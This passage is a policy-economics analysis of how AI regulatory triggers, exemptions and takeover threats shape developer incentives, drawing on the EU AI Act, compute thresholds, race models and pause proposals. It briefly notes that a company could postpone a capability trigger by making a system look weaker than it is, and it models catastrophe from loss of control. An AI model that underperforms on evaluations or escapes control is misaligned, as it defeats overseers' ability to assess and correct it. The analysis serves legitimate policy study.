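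Developers' behavior after the cutoff supports the view that they did not fear the new duties. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found in December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage each about the training data, far less than the Commission's template requires. All three companies had signed a code of practice committing them to publish the full summary. Open Future suggested that they were delaying until enforcement began in August 2026, each waiting for another to publish first.

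In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found no training data summaries from the leading developers. It reviewed five summaries from other developers, and four met the Act's standard. Small open-source teams had written some of those four, so cost cannot explain why the large companies had published none.

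Five months later, as enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. It thought another 20 were missing, and it gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency. Large developers evidently paid more attention to when fines became possible than to when the duties began.

### The value of two extra years

The Commission could not fine anyone before August 2, 2026, so even a developer that launched a new model in August 2025 had a year without enforcement. The exemption moved the first possible fine to August 2, 2027, so its main benefit was one more year. It may also have protected developers from lawsuits. Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties could sue over new models from the first day, whatever the Commission did.

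The Commission also offered leniency to companies that signed the voluntary code of practice, and a company could get it without moving a launch. More than 25 companies signed, according to *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). The Commission at first denied that signatories would get a grace period, then confirmed it in July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, thought the offer might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign.

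Developers of most general-purpose models must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and the training-data summary. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Compliance takes staff and exposes a company to awkward questions about copyright, but the company keeps its model and the income from it. The Commission has said it won't require developers of exempt models to retrain them to remove data used in the past.

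A model that gained the exemption would also soon have fallen behind. Between November 18, 2025 and June 9, 2026, six models set the record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, a new one every 41 days on average. By August 2027, few customers are likely to want a model from July 2025 in its original form. The exemption is worth more if the developer keeps building on the same pre-training run, because the improved versions are also exempt. That benefit ends once a competitor's new pre-training run produces a much better model.

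AI developers could avoid only a small loss by rushing releases, so the lack of a visible rush does not show that they ignore announced dates. A law that took half a company's shares would threaten a much larger loss.

Enforcement had barely begun by the end of summer 2026. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported that the Commission's AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. On August 24 the office sent leading developers formal requests for details of their security practices, according to Mondaq (2026).

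### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The exemption for high-risk systems is much more generous. It has no end date for private users and lapses only if the developer changes the design significantly. The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

These rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the amendment kept the exemption and applied it to the new dates.

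The delay therefore gives developers extra time and also exempts more systems. Under the original law, a company that launched a hiring system in January 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now any hiring system launched before December 2, 2027 is exempt for as long as its design stays much the same. The amendment moved the launch cutoff for this exemption back by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months for products.

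A company with a hiring system due in early 2028 has a reason to launch it in November 2027 instead. It also has a reason not to redesign the system later, even to treat applicants more fairly, because a significant change would bring the system under the rules. If the exemption causes a rush, launches will cluster in late 2027 and again in mid-2028, and major redesigns will become less common afterward. The effect should be weaker for systems sold to public authorities, because those systems must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless of when they were launched.

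The amendment may also make companies less willing to rush before the next deadline, in December 2027. It took effect only six days before the original deadline, so a company that had paid overtime to launch a hiring system in July 2026 got an exemption it could have had by launching in 2027. Companies planning for December 2027 now have to allow for another postponement, which lowers the expected value of launching early.

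### Training compute as a size trigger

The EU and California both use training compute thresholds to decide which developers face stricter rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Developers could respond by keeping their models below these thresholds, as many American banks kept their assets below $10 billion.

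There is little sign that developers kept their models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, two months before the EU duties began, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* database listed more than 30 models above it. Developers had known about the threshold for at least a year by then. Staying below it would have meant giving up the strongest models of the time to avoid some testing and paperwork.

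Far fewer models have passed California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and projected that around 30 models would pass it by the start of 2027 if trends continued. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below California's. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

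A compute estimate below California's line, like the one for GPT-5, does not show that a developer was avoiding it. A company indifferent to the law would also use less compute if better methods made the same model cheaper. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations in the first year would take 2.5 × 10^25 in the second and about 6 × 10^24 in the third, which is under the EU line as well. The law would then no longer cover an equally capable model, even though the company's goals had not changed.

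Researchers cannot yet test whether AI models cluster just below a regulatory threshold, as they have for banks, because developers rarely publish their training compute and outside estimates are too rough. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, so the model could be just above the EU threshold or right at California's. Even official figures would leave some doubt, since the Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25. Internal planning documents would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed managers cutting a training run short because of the law.

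Developers could also stay below the EU line through distillation, which means training a large model and using its output to teach a smaller one. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data toward the smaller model's total, but not the compute used to train the large model. If a developer trained a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, kept it off the market, and used 8 × 10^24 to generate training data for a smaller one and train it, the smaller model would be under the 10^25 line. Developers also distill models because small ones are cheaper to run, so finding many distilled models would not prove that developers were avoiding the rule.

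The European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, and it can change the threshold without a new law. The threshold is a proxy for whether a model matches the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the technology improves. These powers make it harder for developers to plan around the threshold, but they depend on officials finding out what a model can do, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

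Efficiency gains would also weaken S. 2938, the bill that would have officials study nationalization. Its testing program starts at 10^26 operations, and only Congress could change that figure. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the program would not have covered GPT-5, whether or not OpenAI had tried to stay below the threshold.

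## Whether a trigger would speed up the race between AI companies

Most of the companies in the earlier cases were responding mainly to a government, but AI developers also respond to each other. They are in a race where each gains by arriving before its rivals and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If a trigger gave one developer a reason to hurry, the others might hurry to keep up. But a trigger might also slow all of them down by making winning worth less.

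Nobody has seen a race between AI companies finish, so economists study it with mathematical models. Gan (2026) built one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that is detailed enough to test the effect of a trigger.

### Three labs and a shared danger

In Gan's model, three AI companies, or labs, already have systems that can do all the software engineering in AI research. They compete to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research into stronger systems and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

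A lab that finishes sooner gets its money sooner and has a better chance of leading the market. A head start doesn't guarantee market leadership, since customers can switch to a later system. Labs that don't become the leader still have a business worth something.

Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all three labs. Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each stronger system arrives, but it also means people live longer with the dangerous systems that already exist. In Gan's main scenario, the extra safety research matters more, so slower research reduces the risk.

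Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe each month if none has happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

### When a lab accepts another month

A lab in the race accepts another month of delay only if the danger avoided is greater than

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

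N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that money loses by arriving a month later. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The prize share π is the prize's value as a fraction of the labs' total value at the end.

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize share of 0.5. A lab that finishes a month sooner then gains 2.75 percent, with 0.25 percent from getting its money earlier and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. But if it slows down alone, it avoids only a third of the danger that all three would avoid by slowing down together. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percent, which is three times the gain from finishing sooner. Gan calls this the lab's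 hurdle.

Most of the hurdle comes from the contest between labs. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

A rule that set the same research share for every lab would lower the hurdle to 0.25 percent. Some lab wins the prize whatever the common pace, so going faster would only bring the industry's income sooner. The takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent. Waiting that long may be impossible if foreign rivals keep going. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the best result would be a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

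These numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements of any real company. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the contest sensitivity to produce that result. The model therefore cannot show how hard labs are racing now. It is more useful for comparing outcomes when one input changes.

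### A takeover that could come in any month

Gan's equations do not include a takeover. The two triggers below extend them with invented terms and rely on all of the scenario's assumptions.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month that the government takes over, without compensation, every lab that has not finished the race. A lab that has already finished keeps its business and any prize. This is a grandfather clause for labs that finish before the takeover.

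Each month of delay now reduces a lab's expected value by another 1 percent, because the takeover might come during that month. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate, r, from 0.25 to 1.25 percent. The formula multiplies r by the number of labs, so the hurdle rises by three percentage points, to 11.25 percent.

In Gan's scenario, a month of delay never avoids that much danger. It avoids at most about 9.25 percent, when labs are already spending 95 percent of their computing power on research. The model allows no more than that because safety takes the other 5 percent. The labs therefore spend the full 95 percent on research and finish in 14.6 months. If the takeover never comes, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 percent.

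A much smaller threat would have the same result, because the labs reach the ceiling once the chance of takeover passes about a third of a percent a month, or 4 percent a year. Partial compensation would not prevent this. If the government paid half of what each lab was worth, the hurdle would still be about 9.6 percent.

The takeover might come in time to prevent a catastrophe, but a faster race would cancel most of that benefit. Suppose the takeover ended all danger immediately. The overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 65 percent if the labs kept to their old pace, but only to about 73 percent if they sped up in response to the threat of a takeover. If the labs still carried a 20 percent chance of catastrophe under state control, the faster race would leave roughly no benefit.

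Removing the exemption might not remove the incentive to race. Suppose a finished lab earns a steady income but the government could still take it over at any time. Each month of delay then costs the lab a month of private income it might never get back, and the proportional loss is the same as before. The exemption matters more when labs know the takeover date in advance.

The effect of a known date also depends on how close a lab is to finishing. If a takeover were certain to come in month 16 and labs that had finished were exempt, each lab would have to put about 72 percent of its computing power into research to finish in time. If the takeover were due in month 14, no lab could finish first, because the work takes 14.6 months even at the maximum share. The same was true of the company discussed earlier that had a launch it could move.

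### Taking half the prize

Now suppose that the state instead takes half the prize from whichever lab wins, whatever the date. Finishing early no longer protects anything. The prize in Gan's scenario is worth three times as much as one lab's ordinary business, so halving it lowers the prize share π from one half to one third:

1.5 / (1.5 + 3) = 1/3.

The hurdle falls to 5.75 percent. The labs cut research to about 15 percent of their computing power, the takeoff period lengthens to about 25 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 58 percent. The reduction is sizable, but smaller than the best common rule with a 12-month limit would achieve.

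| Trigger | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1% monthly chance of takeover, finished labs spared | 11.25% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% if no takeover comes |
| State takes half the prize, whatever the date | 5.75% | About 15% | About 25 months | About 58% |
| State takes half of every lab, whatever the date | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

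The last row shows that the effect on the race depends on what the state takes. If it takes half of each lab, including the ordinary business and any prize, every outcome is worth half as much as before. The prize is still half of the total, so the labs race exactly as hard. The Sanders share tax is closer to this row than to the one above it. To slow the race, a government would have to take a larger share from the winner than from the other labs, for example through a tax that rises steeply with profits.

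Labs would also have to believe that the state would take its share no matter how early they finished. If they faced both a half-prize rule and a 1 percent monthly chance of takeover, the hurdle would be 8.75 percent, slightly higher than if they faced neither.

The results point in the same direction when Gan assumes a much lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25 percent. The takeover threat again pushes labs to the ceiling and raises the chance of catastrophe to roughly 29 percent, while the half-prize rule lowers it to roughly 20 percent.

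The ceiling is less realistic. The labs in Gan's model get no income from customers during the race, so they lose no revenue by cutting customers off, whereas a real lab would lose revenue it needs to pay for chips. Computing power in the model also doubles every six months whatever happens, although a takeover threat could discourage investors from paying for it. If it doubled only once a year, the labs would need 17.6 months even at the ceiling, which would cancel nearly all of the speed-up.

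### Firms that can answer each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and never changes it, so no lab can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and there is none at or below it.

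Each firm can race, which means developing at top speed, or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety does. Let top speed be 1 and the speed of safety progress be g. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing from the threshold as a single disaster rate, λ, and find two cutoffs:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing;
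- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and nonstop racing is not;
- between the two, either can be stable.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, between the two cutoffs, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race.

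A takeover that could come at any time would end a firm's profits no matter how carefully the firm had behaved. In this model, as in Gan's, the risk of such a takeover acts like a higher discount rate, which Fudenberg and Koh find favors racing. The effect disappears if the danger above the threshold is constant, because looking further ahead then gives a firm no extra reason to be careful.

A capability trigger could instead slow the race. Suppose the chance of a government takeover is zero while firms stay at or below the safety threshold and rises as they go further above it. To a firm that cares only about profit, losing everything to a takeover is as bad as losing it to a disaster. The trigger therefore adds to the disaster rate, which favors pacing. Fudenberg and Koh did not study takeovers, but this follows from their assumption that disaster affects the firms only by ending their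 profits.

Such a trigger depends on knowing what the firms have built. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new system until they deploy it. If safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, a firm that hides its work for six months can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Longer delays in detection make pacing harder to sustain when the danger is between the two cutoffs. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A trigger that covers only products on sale, as the Kill Switch Act's would, does not solve this problem.

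### The number of competitors

A takeover could also change how many companies are racing. In the best-known early model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, points out that the model omits how rivals watch and respond to each other over time. But later work has kept the basic trade-off between safety and speed.

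*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends that model to different numbers of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is a reason to doubt that a smaller prize would end the race altogether.

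In Gan's scenario, labs use only 11 percent of their computing power for research when there are two of them, but 95 percent, the ceiling, when there are four. A government that merged three labs into two might therefore slow the race once it had taken control. It would still have to deal with the months before the takeover, when each lab would be trying to finish first.

Taking over one lab and running it slowly would reduce the risk less than slowing all of them. If one of the three labs in Gan's model nearly stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction from slowing all three to the same degree. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, rivals slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution, and a cautious public project can encourage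 private firms to take more care. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A trigger that prompted one company to jump ahead could therefore make its rivals less careful, even if they were not worried about the trigger. However, the players had much less at stake than a company's directors, and no regulator was watching them.

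### What employees and companies have asked for

Many people inside the leading labs say they want a way to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, employees of several labs published a letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Other senior executives signed too, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

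The letter asked for the means to slow development later and, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI had already called for an international organization able to slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, Amodei argued publicly for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea.

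These statements fit the models well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that no lab can risk doing so alone. A company that would lose by slowing down alone can still gain from a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita made the same point about companies that call for regulation while spending billions on the race.

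The statements could also lead developers to speed up before any limits take effect. A developer that signs a call for tools to slow AI development has reason to expect that someone will use them, and may want to finish its next big training run first. It is unknown whether any developer has brought work forward for this reason.

### Work saved up for the end of a pause

The AI Futures Project responded to the letter in early August with four proposals for the United States, which could apply before any international deal:

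| Proposal | Main requirement | How a company might get ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Finish a training run before the pause, or prepare data during it |
| Minimum shares | For example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Do more research before the rule starts |
| Older models only | AI may assist AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Finish a strong model well before the rule starts |
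| Risk limit | Outside assessors cap each company's danger, perhaps at 1% a month | Persuade the assessors that its systems are safe |

The table's last column goes beyond the AI Futures Project's own warnings. The nine-month rule in effect exempts models finished at least nine months earlier, so the cutoff moves forward over time. If Congress announced the rule a year ahead, a company that finished a strong model within the first three months could use it for research from the day the rule began, while a company that finished the same model in month 12 would have to wait until month 21.

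The project warned that companies could "frontload" data generation during a pause by using their existing models to produce training material, then training on it as soon as the pause ended. It suggested that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers produce. Limits on training also wouldn't stop people from finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

Computing power can also build up during a pause. The AI Futures Project calls this buildup "dry tinder" and worries that it could lead to very fast progress when an international agreement ends. The group thinks this matters less for a pause in one country, which could last only about a year before Chinese developers caught up.

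Gan's equations suggest that pausing all research on stronger systems for a year would delay its completion by only about five months. The labs' computing power would keep growing during the pause, so they would have four times as much when they resumed. If they devoted the same share of it to research as before, they would then need about 11 months to finish instead of 18. The pause may still be worthwhile, because safety researchers would get the whole year to work before stronger systems appear.

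Limiting the computing power labs can use for research after the pause could preserve more of the delay. Gan (2026) calculates in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that a lab starting a year late could repeat its original schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. If the government limited research to that one-eighth after the pause, the labs would finish a full year late.

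The AI Futures Project's preferred start date gives companies more notice. Its members agree that strong limits should begin by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. Because this trigger depends on capability, a company could postpone it by making a system look weaker than it is. The project expects testers to detect this by training the system further on the relevant tasks. But it also says the government could require a simple pause today with almost no preparation, which would leave companies little time to rush.

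### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

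The accord contains no trigger. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so companies have nothing to get ahead of. Its text allows for the steps to become law, but that would only make the audits compulsory.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because each lab would still gain as much from speed. The accord could make the race safer if audits led to more safety work. In Gan's calculation, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs increase research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. This assumes that the labs do the extra safety work, but the accord does not require any particular amount, and companies need not publish the audit results.

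Gan also thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, since each lab would gain by breaking it. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a slower pace without government intervention if the danger is high enough and each can quickly see when the other speeds up. An accord that required companies to share what their unreleased models can do would therefore do more to slow the race than one that only checked their safety controls.

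### Whether labs can go any faster

One objection is that the labs are already going as fast as they can, in which case a takeover threat could not speed them up. The pressure that Axios described and the labs' wish for a rule that would bind their competitors are both consistent with this.

Gan's model supports the objection under some assumptions. In surveys of AI researchers, the typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent, far below the 75 percent in the main scenario. If the danger at full speed is 10 percent, a month of delay reduces it so little that Gan's labs raise their research share to the maximum even without a prize. They also do this at the original 75 percent if the takeoff period is as short as 12 months and the contest sensitivity stays at 0.075. A takeover threat changes nothing in either case, because the labs' research share is already at its maximum.

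Even in the main scenario, the threat shortens the takeoff period by only 3.4 months, while a common rule could lengthen it by more than four years. Losing a possible slowdown is therefore a greater worry than the extra speed. A badly written trigger could cause that loss by damaging trust between companies that were close to agreeing on a slower pace.

The objection is weaker for releases than for research. Fudenberg and Koh note a gap between the capabilities AI companies have deployed and those they have built internally, which are often private. Even a lab already training new models at full speed could respond to a takeover threat by releasing a finished model early, which takes little new investment. The threat would therefore probably do more to weaken the safety standards that delay releases than to speed up research.

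## Writing a trigger that does not reward a rush

Companies rush when a rule exempts those that finish before a cut-off date. Lawmakers control that incentive through the date they choose, the length of the notice, the price the state pays owners and how abruptly the duties begin. Existing laws include examples of each choice.

### Cut-off dates in the past

People cannot rush to qualify for an exemption if its deadline passed before anyone heard of it. In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, Nash therefore recommends basing exemptions on what people did before the government announced its plans.

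American fishery managers use control dates to discourage a rush. When they begin to consider limiting the number of boats in a fishery, they publish a notice that anyone who starts fishing there after a stated date may not get a permit later. The limits can take years to write, and a newcomer who buys a boat in the meantime risks being left without a permit. The managers may still settle on a different date, so some people enter anyway, hoping the managers will choose a later one.

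Tax changes often apply from the day the government announces them. On October 30, 2024, the British government raised its main capital gains tax rates for sales made from that day, so nobody could sell at the old rates after hearing the news. But the press had speculated about a rise for months, and owners who believed the speculation had plenty of time to sell.

Land-use law can also set an earlier cutoff date. Under the pending-ordinance rule, which Pennsylvania and some other states follow, a city can refuse a building permit for a project that a proposed zoning change would forbid. In Massachusetts, a statute exempts permits issued before the first published notice of the public hearing on a zoning change, according to a passage quoted in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008). But a city could stall an unpopular project by proposing a change it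 never intends to pass.

Early dates also work less well once people expect them. Some governments hand out tradable rights to pollute or fish in proportion to past use. Costello and Grainger show in *Grandfathering with Anticipation* that firms expecting such a market overproduce to build their record, and that the result can be much worse than no regulation. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules* (2023) quotes Grainger as saying these markets are now too familiar to surprise anyone.

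For an AI trigger, Congress could exempt only systems released before September 29, 2025, when senators introduced S. 2938. Developers could not rush to meet that date, which has already passed. But AI systems go out of date so quickly that the exemption would protect very little that customers still use, and companies would have almost as much reason to invest less as they would without it. Developers would also learn that the next rule might reach back to the first bill on its subject, so they might rush whenever they suspected that someone was drafting one.

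### How far back a law can reach

The usual objection to an early date is that companies relied on the law as it stood. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls this argument circular because people expect an exemption only if governments usually grant one. Courts give reliance more weight than Kaplow does, but they still leave lawmakers considerable discretion.

The U.S. Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was legal at the time. For other laws, courts assume that a new rule applies only to the future unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A retroactive rule needs a rational purpose, and preventing a rush can be one. In 1980 Congress required employers that left a shared pension plan to pay part of the plan's debts. The law passed in September but applied to employers that had left since late April, because Congress worried that companies would leave while it debated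 the bill. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the five months of retroactive coverage in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. R.A. Gray & Co.* (1984). Congress dropped the retroactive charges the same year.

A trigger that applies to conduct from decades earlier is legally riskier. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court blocked the use of a 1992 law to charge retired miners' health care costs to a company that had left coal mining in 1965.

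EU law has a stronger presumption against retroactivity. A measure can take effect before its publication only if its purpose requires an earlier date and it respects people's legitimate expectations. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a Dutch tax law in *Stichting "Goed Wonen"* (2005). The Netherlands passed the law in December 1995 but applied it from the evening in March of that year when the government announced it. The Court held that a country may exceptionally do this to stop people from exploiting the delay with contrived deals, if it has warned businesses clearly enough for them to understand the consequences. As in the United States, criminal penalties cannot apply retroactively.

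Congress could probably apply a civil AI trigger to systems released after a bill is introduced. Prison terms, such as those in the Sanders and Casar ban, could apply only to what people did after the bill became law, though that might include continuing to run an older system.

### Freezes and short notice

A freeze forbids new activity while lawmakers write the permanent rule. California lets a city adopt an interim zoning ordinance immediately, without the usual hearings, if four-fifths of its council agrees. The ordinance lasts 45 days, and the council can extend it to about two years. A freeze does not automatically entitle owners to payment, though they can lose a great deal while it lasts. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that owners were automatically owed payment for a 32-month halt to building around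 Lake Tahoe.

Without a freeze, officials can still shorten the notice period, but that leaves people less time to argue about the rule and prepare for it. McDermott, who led the study of the Phoenix Islands closure, explained in *Fishing activity skyrocketed ahead of ban in South Pacific area* (2018) that a conservation policy needs the support of the people it affects, and that winning their support takes time.

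A rule can give different people different amounts of notice. The November 2026 chip rule took effect for new business within three days but gave data centers already serving Chinese customers 90 days to get a license. An AI law could likewise stop new releases at once and give older systems a year to comply. Kaplow considers a general delay the worst common form of relief because it also covers people who have not yet invested, who may rush to benefit from the old rules. He ranks an exemption limited to past investment second worst and compensation best, since compensation allows the harmful activity to stop immediately.

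MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes in its *Summary* (2026) a short AI pause that could follow a "warning shot", an accident that convinces governments that a catastrophe may be close. The pause would give them time to put lasting measures in place. Developers could not predict when such an accident would happen, so they could not plan a launch around it. But MIRI also notes that a catastrophe might come without a warning shot, and then a pause that depended on one would never start.

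A freeze's scope matters as much as its start date. A ban on releases alone would stop early launches, but developers could still train stronger systems and release them together when the freeze ended. A ban on large training runs alone would let companies release finished models with less testing. Preventing both would require a freeze on both activities, which would be more expensive and harder to pass.

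### Paying owners without paying for overbuilding

Dana (1995) argued in *Natural Preservation and the Race to Develop* that landowners who expect unpaid conservation limits have a reason to build before the limits arrive, and that paying them would reduce the race. However, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) had found in *The Taking of Land* that if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it, paying nothing is efficient, while full payment encourages owners to build too much.

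Suppose a building costs 100 and would be worth 130, but there is a 40 percent chance that a new highway will run through it. Its value is then 78 on average, less than it costs, so nobody should build it. An owner who expects no compensation if the highway comes will not build, but one who expects to be paid the building's full value will, because he ends up with 130 either way.

Suppose the empty land is worth 50 and there is a 40 percent chance that the government will ban building on it without compensation. The owner expects to lose 20, and would pay up to 20 to build early and escape the ban. A fixed payment of 50 for the land removes this reason to hurry. It also does not encourage overbuilding, because the payment is the same with or without a building. So Dana's argument and the 1984 result are compatible if the government fixes the price before owners can change it.

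Britain fixed a price this way when it nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. It based compensation on the estimated value of the companies' shares in the six months before the election of February 28, 1974, which brought the Labour Party to power with a promise to nationalize the companies. Former owners complained that the formula ignored inflation and their companies' growth over the next three years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986).

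American law allows less freedom because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means market value when the government takes the property. Courts can leave out any increase in value that the government's own project caused, but a company that doubled in value by attracting customers could claim that increase. AI companies are growing so quickly that a price from two years before a takeover might be far too low to satisfy a court.

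A takeover also differs from a highway project because the state keeps using what it takes. A data center that costs 100 and earns 130 is worth building even if the government may later run it. But with a 40 percent chance of takeover and no payment for new assets, the owner can expect only 78, less than the cost, and will not build. If the government promised to refund the cost of 100, the owner could expect 118 and would build. A sensible formula would therefore fix the value of the business at an early date and add the documented cost of later chips and buildings, without paying extra for a model that the company had rushed onto the market. Companies might then overstate their construction costs, so auditors would have to check them.

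Economists disagree about how much the payment rule affects investment. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, found that it makes no difference in a model where landowners authorize how much land the government acquires. That assumption does not fit a few AI companies facing a national legislature. Blume and colleagues conceded that more payment may be necessary when officials treat land as free because its cost does not appear in their budget. Kaplow replied that officials usually do not receive a project's benefits either, so making them pay all the costs could lead them to do too little.

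### Avoiding a cliff

When a rule takes full effect at a single threshold, a small difference in size or timing can be worth a lot of money. The Sanders share tax takes half of a company whose AI receipts pass $200 million. The tax could be made gradual by raising the government's share steadily from zero at $200 million to half at $1 billion, or by taking half of only the value above the threshold, as income tax brackets do. The table assumes that a company's value rises in proportion to its receipts, with $200 million of receipts worth 200.

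| Receipts | Owners keep under the bill | Owners keep if the share rises steadily | Owners keep if only value above the line counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199 million | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| $201 million | 100.5 | 200.9 | 200.5 |
| $400 million | 200 | 350 | 300 |
| $900 million | 450 | 506 | 550 |
| $1 billion | 500 | 500 | 600 |

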